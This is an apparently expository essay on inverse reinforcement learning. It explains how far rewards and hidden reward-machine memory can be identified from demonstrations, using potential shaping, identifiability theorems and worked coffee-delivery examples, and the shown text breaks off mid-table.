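# Identifying a reward and its hidden memory from behaviour

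## What is being inferred when a goal depends on the past?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent, which may be a driver, a mouse in a maze or a person at work, is called the demonstrator, and whoever studies the record is called the observer. The observer looks for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each moment. The recorded behaviour should make sense as an attempt to make the total of these numbers large.

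The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the two uses that Ng and Russell had in mind when they formalised the problem in 2000. A reward function might be used in models of how humans and animals learn, or as the objective for an artificial agent that has to do well in some domain. Ng and Russell also thought that a reward often describes behaviour more concisely than a policy does.

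Many ordinary goals depend on the past, so they don't fit the usual assumption that the reward at each moment depends only on the situation at that moment. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether it is good for the patient to take a pill now depends on when they took the last one. Someone watching such a robot has to infer both what earns it reward and what it keeps track of, because neither is visible.

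### Decision processes and noisy demonstrators

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. A reward one step later is worth γ times as much. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted return, the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over everything that might happen.

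Real demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, so most of the theory works with a soft-optimal one. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value divided by a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes for nearly random choices and a low one for nearly perfect ones. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the equations for temperature 1. The value of action a in state s is

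Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state),

and the value of a state is

V(s) = log of the sum, over all actions a, of exp Q(s, a).

These are the soft Bellman equations. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. Kang proves that for any given reward the equations have exactly one bounded solution, so the reward determines a single policy. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the policy, and its solution is not unique.

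Machine learning and econometrics explain the randomness in the demonstrator's choices differently. In machine learning, the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied (the entropy of its policy). In econometrics, it always takes the best option, but a random shock that only it can see shifts the appeal of each option at each step. Kang shows that under the standard normalisations both explanations give the same choice probabilities, so no amount of recorded behaviour could distinguish them.

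The observer's data may be either demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is a record of the states the demonstrator passed through and the actions it took. In a comparison, someone who has the goal looks at two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and reports which is better.

### Rewards with a memory

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, action and next state. A history-dependent reward (called "non-Markovian" in the literature) also depends on what happened earlier, so formally its input is the whole sequence so far. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017) point out in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* that no table can list such a reward, because the number of possible histories is infinite. The reward therefore has to be specified by a compact description instead.

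Most work on inferring these rewards now describes them as reward machines, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) develops at length. A reward machine is a finite automaton, with a fixed number of memory states and rules for moving between them. As the agent moves through the world, the machine reads a label for the event that just occurred, such as "in the office". The label and the current memory state together determine the next memory state and the reward. Any Markov reward is a reward machine with a single memory state, so the standard problem is a special case of this one.

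Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot count without limit how many times the agent has reached a place. It can represent bounded counts and timers. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) analyses recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. One node supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds, so the reward for visiting it depends on whether the mouse received water there in the previous 90 seconds. If time advances in fixed steps, a reward machine can express this rule by using a chain of memory states to track the 90 seconds, though the machine would not be especially small.

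Pairing each world state with each memory state gives the product process, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) defines explicitly. From the pair (s, u), action a leads to (s′, u′) with the ordinary probability of reaching s′ if the machine goes from u to u′ on reading the label of s′, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward depends only on u and that label, so it is Markov over pairs and the usual equations apply. The demonstrator acts in the product process, but the observer sees only the world state in each pair.

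This set-up only allows hidden memory in the goal, not in the world. As *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes, reward machines let the reward depend on history but keep the dynamics Markov.

### "Markov" is relative to a description

The product process also shows that a reward is history-dependent only relative to a choice of what the state includes. Brafman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for having coffee if someone issued a "bring-coffee" command earlier. This reward depends on history if the state records only where things are now. Adding one entry for whether the command was issued makes the reward Markov without changing which behaviour it rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a goal that counts only the first time the agent achieves it, which requires just one extra bit. Both papers credit the general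 construction to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996.

If the state includes the entire past, every reward is Markov and the distinction seems empty. But an observer using that state would never see the same one twice, and so could learn nothing from repetition. Even a short history can add many states. Sheng and colleagues calculate that describing a mouse's situation by two successive positions instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 16,129. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the reward is Markov in the description the observer actually has and, if it isn't, how little memory would need to be added to make it Markov.

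### The coffee example

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduce reward machines using the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and carry it to an office. A repeating version of that task, set in one hallway, is small enough to solve by hand.

At each step a person leaves the hallway, visits either the coffee machine (c) or the office (o), and returns to the hallway. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the person has fetched coffee since the last office visit, and 0 otherwise. Fetching coffee gives no reward, and fetching a second cup before visiting the office doesn't increase the reward there. The observer sees a single world state, the hallway, and a string of visits such as c, o, o, c, c, o.

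One bit of memory is enough, because the person is either empty-handed or carrying. The table shows the whole reward machine and the value of each visit when γ is 0.9.

| Memory state | Visit | Reward | Next memory state | Value Q of the visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | c | 0 | carrying | 0.9 V(carrying) |
| empty | o | 0 | empty | 0.9 V(empty) |
| carrying | c | 0 | carrying | 0.9 V(carrying) |
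| carrying | o | 1 | empty | 1 + 0.9 V(empty) |

With temperature 1, the two soft Bellman equations are

V(empty) = log[ exp(0.9 V(carrying)) + exp(0.9 V(empty)) ]

V(carrying) = log[ exp(0.9 V(carrying)) + exp(1 + 0.9 V(empty)) ].

Write D for V(carrying) − V(empty), the worth of having a cup in hand. Taking the factor exp(0.9 V(empty)) out of each bracket gives

V(empty) = 0.9 V(empty) + log[ 1 + exp(0.9 D) ]

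V(carrying) = 0.9 V(empty) + log[ e + exp(0.9 D) ].

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves one equation in one unknown:

D = log[ (e + exp(0.9 D)) / (1 + exp(0.9 D)) ].

The right side falls as D rises, so there is only one solution, and a few rounds of trial and error put it at D = 0.510. The equation for V(empty) then gives V(empty) = 10 × log(1 + exp(0.459)) = 9.49, and V(carrying) is 10.00. (These look large for a task that can pay at most 1 every other step. About two thirds of each figure is the entropy bonus that comes with soft-optimal choice.)

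The probability of each choice depends on the difference in value between the two options. When the person is empty-handed, going to the coffee machine is worth 0.9 D = 0.459 more than going to the office, so the person fetches coffee with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.459)) = 0.613 and goes to the office without it the other 38.7% of the time. When the person is carrying a cup, going to the office is worth 1 − 0.459 = 0.541 more, and the person goes there with probability 0.632.

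Topper and colleagues use a slightly different model of noise. They apply the exponential rule to the values an optimal agent would compute, without the smoothed maximum. This changes little here, since the two probabilities are 0.616 and 0.629 at the same temperature.

### What an observer who ignores history would conclude

If the observer assumes a Markov reward, they can learn from the record only how often the person goes to each place, because there is one state.

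The last visit determines the memory, since the person is carrying after c and empty-handed after o. The long-run share of office visits, p, therefore equals the share of time spent empty-handed. The person chooses the office at rate 0.387 when empty-handed and 0.632 when carrying, so p = 0.387p + 0.632(1 − p), which gives p = 0.508.

In the observer's one-state model, both visits lead back to the same hallway, so the value of the future is the same either way and cancels out. The difference in reward is then the log-odds of the choice, log(0.508/0.492), or about 0.03 in favour of the office. This fitted reward implies that the person hardly cares where they go, even though a full unit of reward is at stake each time there is a cup to deliver.

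The error is worse if someone uses the fitted reward to choose actions. A robot that maximised this reward without noise would go to the office at every step and never use the coffee machine. If it started empty-handed, it would earn nothing by the person's own standard, whereas the person earns about 0.31 per step despite wandering.

Something similar happens outside toy arithmetic. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian et al., 2020) compared its method for multi-stage tasks with a memoryless one. According to Topper and colleagues' summary, memoryless inference does poorly when the true reward depends on history, and often returns no reward at all. In the coffee example, this is because coffee is worth fetching at one moment and pointless at the next, so averaging over the two moments cancels nearly all of the reward.

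More data would not have helped this observer, because the problem is how the observer organises it. Kang's standard data set is a collection of separate triples, each a state, an action and the next state. In the coffee record, every such triple is either "hallway, c, hallway" or "hallway, o, hallway", so the observer can recover only the overall rate of office visits, 50.8%. When the record is kept in order, it shows that the person goes to the office 63.2% of the time after a coffee visit and 38.7% of the time after an office visit. For this reason, Topper and colleagues attach to each action the sequence of labels that preceded it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, use the history policy, which is the most an observer could learn from behaviour alone: the probability of each action given the current state and all earlier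 states.

### Three things the observer does not know

The obvious unknowns are the four rewards in the third column of the table. Even an observer who knew exactly when the person was carrying coffee would have only two choice probabilities from which to infer four rewards. Some of this ambiguity is familiar from Markov rewards, where potential shaping (adding a discounted difference of potentials between successive states) leaves optimal behaviour unchanged.

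The observer must also infer the memory's transitions, meaning which events move the person from one memory state to another. For example, coffee might go cold after three steps, or only the first delivery of the morning might count. These rules define different machines even if the rewards are the same. Work on recovering machines from demonstrations varies in how much of this it takes as given. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, assume that the observer sees the labels. Their 2026 paper removes this assumption, so the observer must also infer which states count as the same event.

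It is also easy to assume, without noticing, that the goal involves memory. Topper and colleagues give their algorithm the number of memory states in the true machine, three or four in their experiments, so it does not have to infer whether there is any memory at all. In the coffee record, the gap between 63.2% and 38.7% establishes that something carries over from one visit to the next. It is harder to tell whether that something belongs to the reward, because a person with no interest in delivering coffee who tended to alternate between the two places out of habit could produce the same percentages.

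## How much of a Markov reward can behaviour reveal?

An observer with unlimited data still cannot fully determine a reward from behaviour, even in the Markov case, where the goal involves no memory. Any ambiguity from hidden memory adds to this.

The simplest reward, zero everywhere, fits anything the demonstrator might do, because every policy gets the same total and is therefore optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to a 1998 paper by Russell. A slightly less trivial reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the demonstrator did in that state, and 0 otherwise. It also fits the behaviour perfectly, but only restates it.

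According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Ng and Russell described all the rewards compatible with the behaviour of a perfectly optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state. They then chose the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This choice is a convention, since the behaviour is equally consistent with every compatible reward.

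Noisy demonstrators are more informative. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the zero-reward example has given the false impression that no reward is ever identifiable. A soft-optimal demonstrator with zero reward and the same number of actions in every state would choose uniformly at random, so any consistent preference for one action rules out zero reward. How often the demonstrator takes a worse action also indicates how much worse that action is.

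### Potential shaping

Some ambiguity survives the noise. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted total changes by

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The total therefore changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the demonstrator does. Since the demonstrator doesn't choose where it starts, its ranking of plans stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds for optimal policies in every environment.

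Kang checks that potential-based shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged, as it does optimal ones. Shaping lowers V(s) and every Q(s, a) in a state by the same amount, the potential Φ(s), so the choice probabilities don't change.

The coffee example becomes a Markov problem if the person carries an open cup that the observer can see, which gives two visible states, empty and carrying. If we shape the reward with a potential of 0 for empty and 1 for carrying, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.9 for fetching a first cup, 0 for delivering it, and −0.1 for going back to the coffee machine with a full cup. A person with this reward for picking coffee up behaves exactly like one who is rewarded for delivering it.

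### The exact set of compatible rewards

For soft-optimal demonstrators there is a formula for every reward that fits. The log-probability of an action is (Q(s, a) − V(s)) divided by the temperature. Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and rearranging, gives

r(s, a) = temperature × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state),

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of the action and v is the demonstrator's value function V. The observer doesn't know V, and Cao and colleagues prove that any other function v would do as well. To see why, choose any v and define r by the formula. The soft Bellman equations then have the solution Q(s, a) = temperature × log π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the smoothed maximum of these Q values is exactly v(s), and the resulting policy is π again.

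Magnac and Thesmar had reached the equivalent result for economists' choice models in 2002. Kang combines the two in the statement that two rewards on states and actions produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ambiguity is the same under the noise model that Topper and colleagues use.

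Here are three of the rewards that fit the hallway behaviour at temperature 1.

| State | Visit | Paid on delivery | Paid on pickup | v set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | coffee | 0 | 0.9 | −0.49 |
| empty | office | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| carrying | coffee | 0 | −0.1 | −1.00 |
| carrying | office | 1 | 0 | −0.46 |
| v(empty) | | 9.49 | 9.49 | 0 |
| v(carrying) | | 10.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

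In the last column, the reward is the log-probability of each choice. This reward describes someone who ignores the future and finds every visit unpleasant, some more than others. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one value of v for each state. In the hallway there are two. One of the n is of little interest, because adding a constant to v only adds a constant to every reward.

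This count depends on what the observer takes the states to be. Someone who sees only "hallway" has a single state and so, under the theory, only one free number, the constant. Their estimate of 0.03 in favour of the office is wrong, even though it is therefore unique up to that constant.

The count also assumes that the observer knows the temperature and the discount. If the temperature is unknown, the observer can multiply it and all the rewards by the same factor without changing the behaviour. The behaviour is also consistent with any discount γ, because the formula gives a compatible reward for each one. It does so for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one produced by habit alone.

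The count of n applies to rewards that depend only on the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, behaviour constrains only its average over the possible next states. Suppose the coffee machine fails one time in ten. A reward of 1 for a visit that yields coffee and −9 for one that doesn't averages to zero, so it produces the same behaviour as a reward of zero either way. Skalse and colleagues call changes that preserve this average S′-redistribution, and prove that these changes and potential shaping together account for all the ambiguity that a soft-optimal policy leaves.

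### Assumptions that narrow the set

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward for one action known in every state. Kang's example is a classic model of when to replace a bus engine, in which the cost of a new engine is part of the specification. If the known reward is zero and the temperature is 1, the formula for that action becomes

V(s) = γ · (expected V of the next state) − log π(known action|s).

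This has exactly one solution, and all the other rewards follow from it. In the hallway, setting the reward for every coffee visit to zero recovers the reward for delivery, while setting the reward for every office visit to zero gives the reward for pickup instead. Kang calls the assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any behaviour. But this also means that a wrong choice of known reward fits the behaviour just as well as the right one.

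Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is riskier, because behaviour can contradict it. All actions in a state then have the same immediate reward, so any preference between them must come from where they lead. The hallway person's choices when empty-handed imply that carrying is worth 0.51 more than being empty-handed, but their choices when carrying imply that it is worth 0.60 less, so no state-only reward can produce both. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward that does fit is unique up to a constant exactly when no non-constant v gives all the actions in each state the same expected next value.

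Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on this assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from a learned policy's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward term and a shaping term. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only log π(a|s). Separating the reward from the shaping also requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics and sufficiently connected states.

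One can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends earlier results by Cao and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues (2024) to continuous states and actions with a fixed horizon. It proves that behaviour leaves a combination of weights undetermined exactly when the corresponding reward amounts to potential shaping wherever the demonstrator could go. These combinations form the kernel of the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value with respect to the weights. The kernel is the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer who knows the dynamics can compute it before recording any behaviour.

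Suppose the observer of the hallway allows only two weights, one for picking up a first cup and one for delivering it. Every non-zero potential also changes the reward for some pointless visit, so no combination of the two weights is pure shaping, and both are identifiable. But their estimates may be very sensitive to error. Under this assumption, V(carrying) equals −log π(coffee|carrying) divided by 1 − γ. If γ were 0.99, an estimate of that probability just 1% too high would lower V(carrying) by about 1, which is enough to move the whole unit of reward from delivery to pickup. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the equations must be well conditioned as well as having a unique solution.

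### What a deadline reveals

Kim and colleagues get a stronger result without restricting the form of the reward. They assume that the task ends after a known number of steps and that the reward doesn't change over time. Because the task ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes, so shaping affects behaviour. At the last step of the day, an empty-handed person paid for delivery would have no reason to fetch coffee and would choose at random, while one paid for pickup would go to the coffee machine 71% of the time.

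In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so behaviour reveals the difference in total reward between any two trajectories. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means recovering the reward for each state and action up to a single constant. Without discounting, each trajectory supplies one linear equation, in which the unknown reward for each state and action is multiplied by the number of times the trajectory visits that pair. Strong identifiability requires enough independent equations to solve for all the rewards up to that constant.

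Kim and colleagues prove that, if every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, a long enough horizon suffices exactly when the process is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. If the process instead always alternates between two groups of states, adding 1 to every reward in one group and subtracting 1 in the other changes the total reward of all trajectories of a given length from the same start by the same amount, so behaviour does not reveal the change. A single action that leaves the state unchanged makes the process aperiodic, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice value to build a maze in which a mouse can stay where it is.

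The result can fail when transitions are random. In one counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state gives 10 more reward than the rest. The demonstrator cannot reach that state more often, so it behaves as it would if all states gave equal reward. Cao and colleagues extend the theorem to random environments in which the demonstrator has enough control, meaning that each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as there are possible next states.

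The demonstrator must also plan around the deadline. Cutting a long recording into short episodes wouldn't help, because the demonstrator was still acting with the later steps in mind. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward may change from step to step, the full ambiguity returns, with a free value for each state at each time.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether this is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate point out that someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator doesn't need the true reward, but someone who wants to understand the demonstrator's preferences does.

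Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and the result of the intended use as functions of the reward. Two rewards are indistinguishable if they produce the same data, and the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if indistinguishable rewards always give the same result. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution can't be told apart from soft-optimal demonstrations, but they have the same optimal policies in the original environment, so a reward inferred from such demonstrations is good enough to compute an optimal policy there. A robot given the pickup reward would fetch and deliver coffee just as well as one given the delivery reward.

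A perfectly optimal person would alternate between the coffee machine and the office whether the reward for each delivery was 1 or 100. An observer therefore couldn't tell which reward applied, or predict how often the person would make mistakes if their choices became noisy.

Changing the discount can distinguish rewards that were equivalent before. If the person stopped caring about the future, they would act at every step as they would at a deadline, and the pickup and delivery rewards would lead to different choices.

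Changed dynamics can do more damage. Suppose the coffee machine breaks and visiting it no longer yields a cup. Under the delivery reward, an empty-handed person has no reason to prefer either place. The pickup reward in the table still assigns 0.9 to an empty-handed visit to the machine, so a robot maximising it would visit the broken machine for ever. Recomputing the shaping formula for the new outcome would avoid this, since the potential would no longer rise. But the original demonstrations never included a visit that failed to produce coffee, so the observer cannot learn from them what reward such a visit should have.

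Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can have any expected value in the new environment. Cao and colleagues show that, for rewards on states and actions, demonstrations under two sufficiently different discount factors or environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

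## How much more ambiguity does hidden memory add?

Hidden memory adds little ambiguity when the observer knows how the memory works, and considerably more when they have to infer it. If the memory can be unlimited, some reward can explain almost any behaviour.

### When the observer knows the memory

Suppose the observer knows the reward machine's starting state and transitions but not its rewards. By reading the labels in the record, they can work out the memory state at every moment. The reward is Markov in the product process, so the formula that Cao and colleagues proved for Markov rewards applies once the pair (s, u) of world state and memory state takes the place of s:

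r((s, u), a) = temperature × log π(a|s, u) + v(s, u) − γ · (expected v of the next pair).

v can still be any function, but it now assigns a number to each pair, so the number of undetermined values grows from one per state to one per pair that can occur.

Shehab and colleagues use the example of a robot that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order, on a grid of 16 cells. Four memory states record which room comes next. That makes 64 pairs of cell and memory state, but 16 of them never occur, because the memory state changes as soon as the robot enters the next room. This leaves 48 free numbers, compared with 16 for a Markov reward on the same grid.

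The figure of 48 applies when the reward may depend on the cell and the action as well as the memory. A reward machine is more restrictive, since its reward depends only on the memory state and the label it reads next. The patrol machine therefore has 4 × 4 = 16 rewards to find, and most choices of v would violate this restriction.

Shaping over the memory states assigns each state u a potential Φ(u) and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward when a label moves the memory from u to u′. Since u and the label determine u′, the result is always a reward machine with the same transitions. Two different choices of Φ never add the same amounts everywhere. If they did, their nonzero difference would grow by a factor of 1/γ at every move, which is impossible with finitely many memory states. So at least one free number remains per memory state, or at least four for the patrol.

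The hallway has only one world state, so its pairs are the two memory states, and both ways of counting give two free numbers. A potential of 1 on "carrying" turns the delivery reward into the pickup reward, as it did when the cup was visible. Hiding the cup adds no ambiguity, provided the observer knows that a coffee visit fills the person's hand and an office visit empties it.

Sometimes behaviour leaves more than one number per memory state undetermined. If a label never occurs in some memory state, behaviour provides no information about the reward for that label in that state. Rewards may also be random. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe an agent that collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary. They prove that two stochastic reward machines lead to the same optimal policy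 if their expected rewards agree after every sequence of labels. So an observer could not learn from optimal behaviour how much the prices vary.

### Engineers shape memory states on purpose

Toro Icarte and colleagues use shaping over memory states to give a learning agent more frequent rewards. In one example, a robot has to deliver a coffee without breaking any decorations. Delivery earns 1, breaking a decoration earns nothing, and either ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, their method assigns a potential of −0.9 before the robot has coffee, −1 once it has coffee, and 0 at the end.

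The shaped reward is 0.09 for each step the robot spends without coffee, 0.1 for each step it spends carrying coffee, and 2 for delivery. Breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 without coffee and 1 with it. The optimal policy is unchanged, but an observer who inferred this reward might well conclude that the robot likes breaking things.

Shaping also works when the agent is unsure of its own memory state. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies agents that read labels through noisy sensors and so have only a belief, which assigns a probability to each memory state. The paper gives each belief a potential. An observer of such an agent could therefore face a free number for every belief that can arise, and there may be far more of these beliefs than memory states.

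The ambiguity from shaping memory states is fairly harmless, even if the world changes. Moving the walls of the patrol grid or making the robot slip more often changes how likely each label is, but not what shaping adds when the label occurs, so the added terms still cancel along every trajectory. An observer with the right transitions and a reward that is wrong only by a potential could still compute an optimal patrol for the rearranged grid.

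This requires the discount to stay the same. The task must also either continue for ever or give every ending the same potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention the condition on endings as a limitation of their method, because it prevents them from giving a bad ending a lower potential than a good one.

### When the observer has to infer the memory

A transition table lists the next memory state for every combination of memory state and label. With n memory states and k labels, there are nk entries, each with n possible values, so there are n^(nk) possible tables. The hallway, with two memory states and two labels, has 16 possible tables. The patrol has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion.

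Behaviour rules out most of them. If two histories end in the same world state and the demonstrator then chooses with different probabilities, the histories must have led to different memory states. In the hallway, this is enough to rule out all but one of the 16 tables. Suppose each record begins with the person empty-handed. In that state, they go to the office 38.7% of the time. After any coffee visit the figure is 63.2%, so coffee must lead to the other memory state. After any office visit it is 38.7% again, so the office must lead back to the first one.

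In larger machines, some of the tables that fit differ only in the names of the memory states. If a machine has n memory states and the starting state is fixed, there are (n − 1)! ways to name the others, which is six for the patrol. With long enough histories, Shehab and colleagues find exactly six tables that fit the patrol, all renamings of the true one. When the observer must also infer the labels, as in the 2026 paper by Shehab and colleagues, 36 solutions remain for the patrol, because each of the six ways to name the memory states can be combined with any of six ways to name the labels.

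Behaviour can't always identify a single machine, even if machines that differ only in the names of their memory states count as the same. The goal is therefore to recover any machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if soft-optimal behaviour under each produces the same history policy. Machines that give the same rewards for every sequence of labels are always policy-equivalent. For machines with a single memory state, the definition reduces to the usual ambiguity of Markov rewards.

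But policy-equivalent machines can also differ substantially. Two histories must have led to different memory states if they result in different behaviour, but they may have done so even if the behaviour is identical.

### Splitting a memory state

Suppose the observer in the hallway example allows three memory states, one too many. With two labels, there are 3⁶ = 729 tables. Checking them by hand shows that 34 fit the record, or 17 if we count tables that differ only in the names of their memory states as one. In nine of the 17, no sequence of visits reaches the third memory state. Six others split "empty-handed" into two states that produce the same behaviour, and the remaining two split "carrying" in the same way.

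Each of these tables has rewards that make the person's behaviour soft-optimal, with three free numbers instead of two. Suppose the memory distinguishes carrying one cup from carrying two or more. If we start from the delivery reward and put a potential of 1 on "two or more", the new reward is 0.9 for fetching a second cup and −0.1 for each cup after that. Delivering a single cup still earns 1, but an office visit with two or more cups earns nothing.

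Someone with this reward wants a second cup almost as much as they want to deliver the first. If the task had no deadline, they would still make each choice with the same probability as the original person. But if there were a deadline and they had one cup in hand and one step left, they would go to the office only 52% of the time, compared with 73% for the original person.

### Memory that the record never exercises

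A memory state that no sequence of labels can reach makes no difference. A rule in the machine that the demonstrator had no occasion to use matters much more.

Suppose the person in the hallway could spill their coffee, but never did so while the observer was watching. The table needs two more entries, one for what a spill does to each memory state. There are four ways to fill them in, and all fit the record equally well. In the sensible version, a spill leaves the person empty-handed. In another, the memory stays at "carrying" after a spill, so a robot built from that table would continue to the office with an empty cup, expecting a reward.

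Shehab and colleagues call this problem partial reachability, where a given environment may never trigger some of the machine's transitions. This is partly why they define policy-equivalence relative to an environment. Two machines that are policy-equivalent in a world without spills may not be in a world with them.

### When success and failure look the same

In the last example in Shehab and colleagues' 2025 paper, two different memory states in the true machine produce the same behaviour, which is the opposite problem to splitting. A robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles, which gives 60 possible arrangements. Its task is to build arrangement a and then arrangement b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d.

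If it succeeds, it earns 1 at every step for ever. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 immediately and nothing after that. The true machine has four memory states: one for the start, one for having built a, one for lasting success and one for lasting failure.

After either outcome, nothing the robot does can affect its reward, so a soft-optimal robot moves blocks at random. It therefore behaves the same way after "a, then b" as after "a, then d, then b". When the search allows four memory states, more than 1,000 transition tables fit the behaviour. Renaming the states gives at most six versions of each machine, so these tables represent more than 160 distinct machines.

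When the search allows only three memory states, only one machine fits, apart from renaming its states. It merges lasting success and lasting failure into one state. An algorithm that selects the smallest machine that fits would choose this one, although the true machine has four states.

The merged machine must have different rewards to produce the same behaviour, which are easy to work out. Shehab and colleagues use a discount of 0.9, so earning 1 at every step from completion onwards is worth 10 at the moment of completion. A machine that gives a reward of 10 for completing the task, 0.2 for passing through d and nothing afterwards creates the same incentives for the robot at every point where its choices matter.

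This reward differs from the original by shaping, with a potential of 10 on lasting success and 0 elsewhere. Different block arrangements or clumsier grippers would not reveal the difference, as long as the robot kept going for ever. But a switch that let the robot end the episode could reveal it. Under the original reward, the robot would lose 1 for every step it gave up by pressing the switch after success, but would lose nothing by pressing it after failure. Under the merged machine, it would lose nothing in either case.

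The merged machine is good enough for copying the robot's block-stacking, but not for finding out whether the robot considers the job done or ruined, because the machine has the same memory state for both.

### When memory is unlimited

Suppose the observer places no limit on the memory, so that the reward may depend on the whole history h. The state of the product process is then the history itself. Take any history policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and define

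r(h, a) = temperature × log π(a|h).

This is the earlier formula with the history in place of the state and v set to zero. A soft-optimal demonstrator with this reward therefore reproduces π exactly.

So any behaviour in which every action remains possible fits the hypothesis that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some history-dependent reward. Stricter hypotheses rule out some of these behaviours. With a Markov reward, the choice probabilities in a given state must be the same on every visit. With n memory states, each state can have at most n different sets of choice probabilities. For example, two memory states could not explain why the hallway person went to the office at three different rates depending on what had happened before.

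Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give a version of this result for language models in *From r to Q*. They treat the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action and all the text so far as the state. They show that, under mild assumptions, any language model is soft-optimal for some reward on these states, but warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. They count two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, where the potential can depend on the entire text.

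Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, try to make practical use of the same mathematics. They show that, in a model trained to imitate demonstrations, the log-probability of each token equals a reward plus the change in value from adding that token to the text. They then use these log-probabilities to train the model further. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up would favour short answers. To correct for this, they subtract the log-probabilities that an earlier version of the model gives to the same tokens.

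In one illustration, changing a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay makes the reward drop at the wrong digit. The paper also reports that models given the extra training consistently do better than the original models on tests of following instructions.

This is good evidence that log-probabilities are useful as a reward, but not that they are what the demonstrators wanted, because the same identity holds for any policy with full support, whatever produced it. Adding a different potential over histories gives another reward that fits the demonstrations just as well.

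The number of free values grows quickly with the amount of memory. The first two rows of the table are for the hallway task when it continues forever, and the last row is for ten decisions from a fixed start.

| What the reward may depend on | Unknown rewards | Numbers that behaviour supplies | Free numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The visit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
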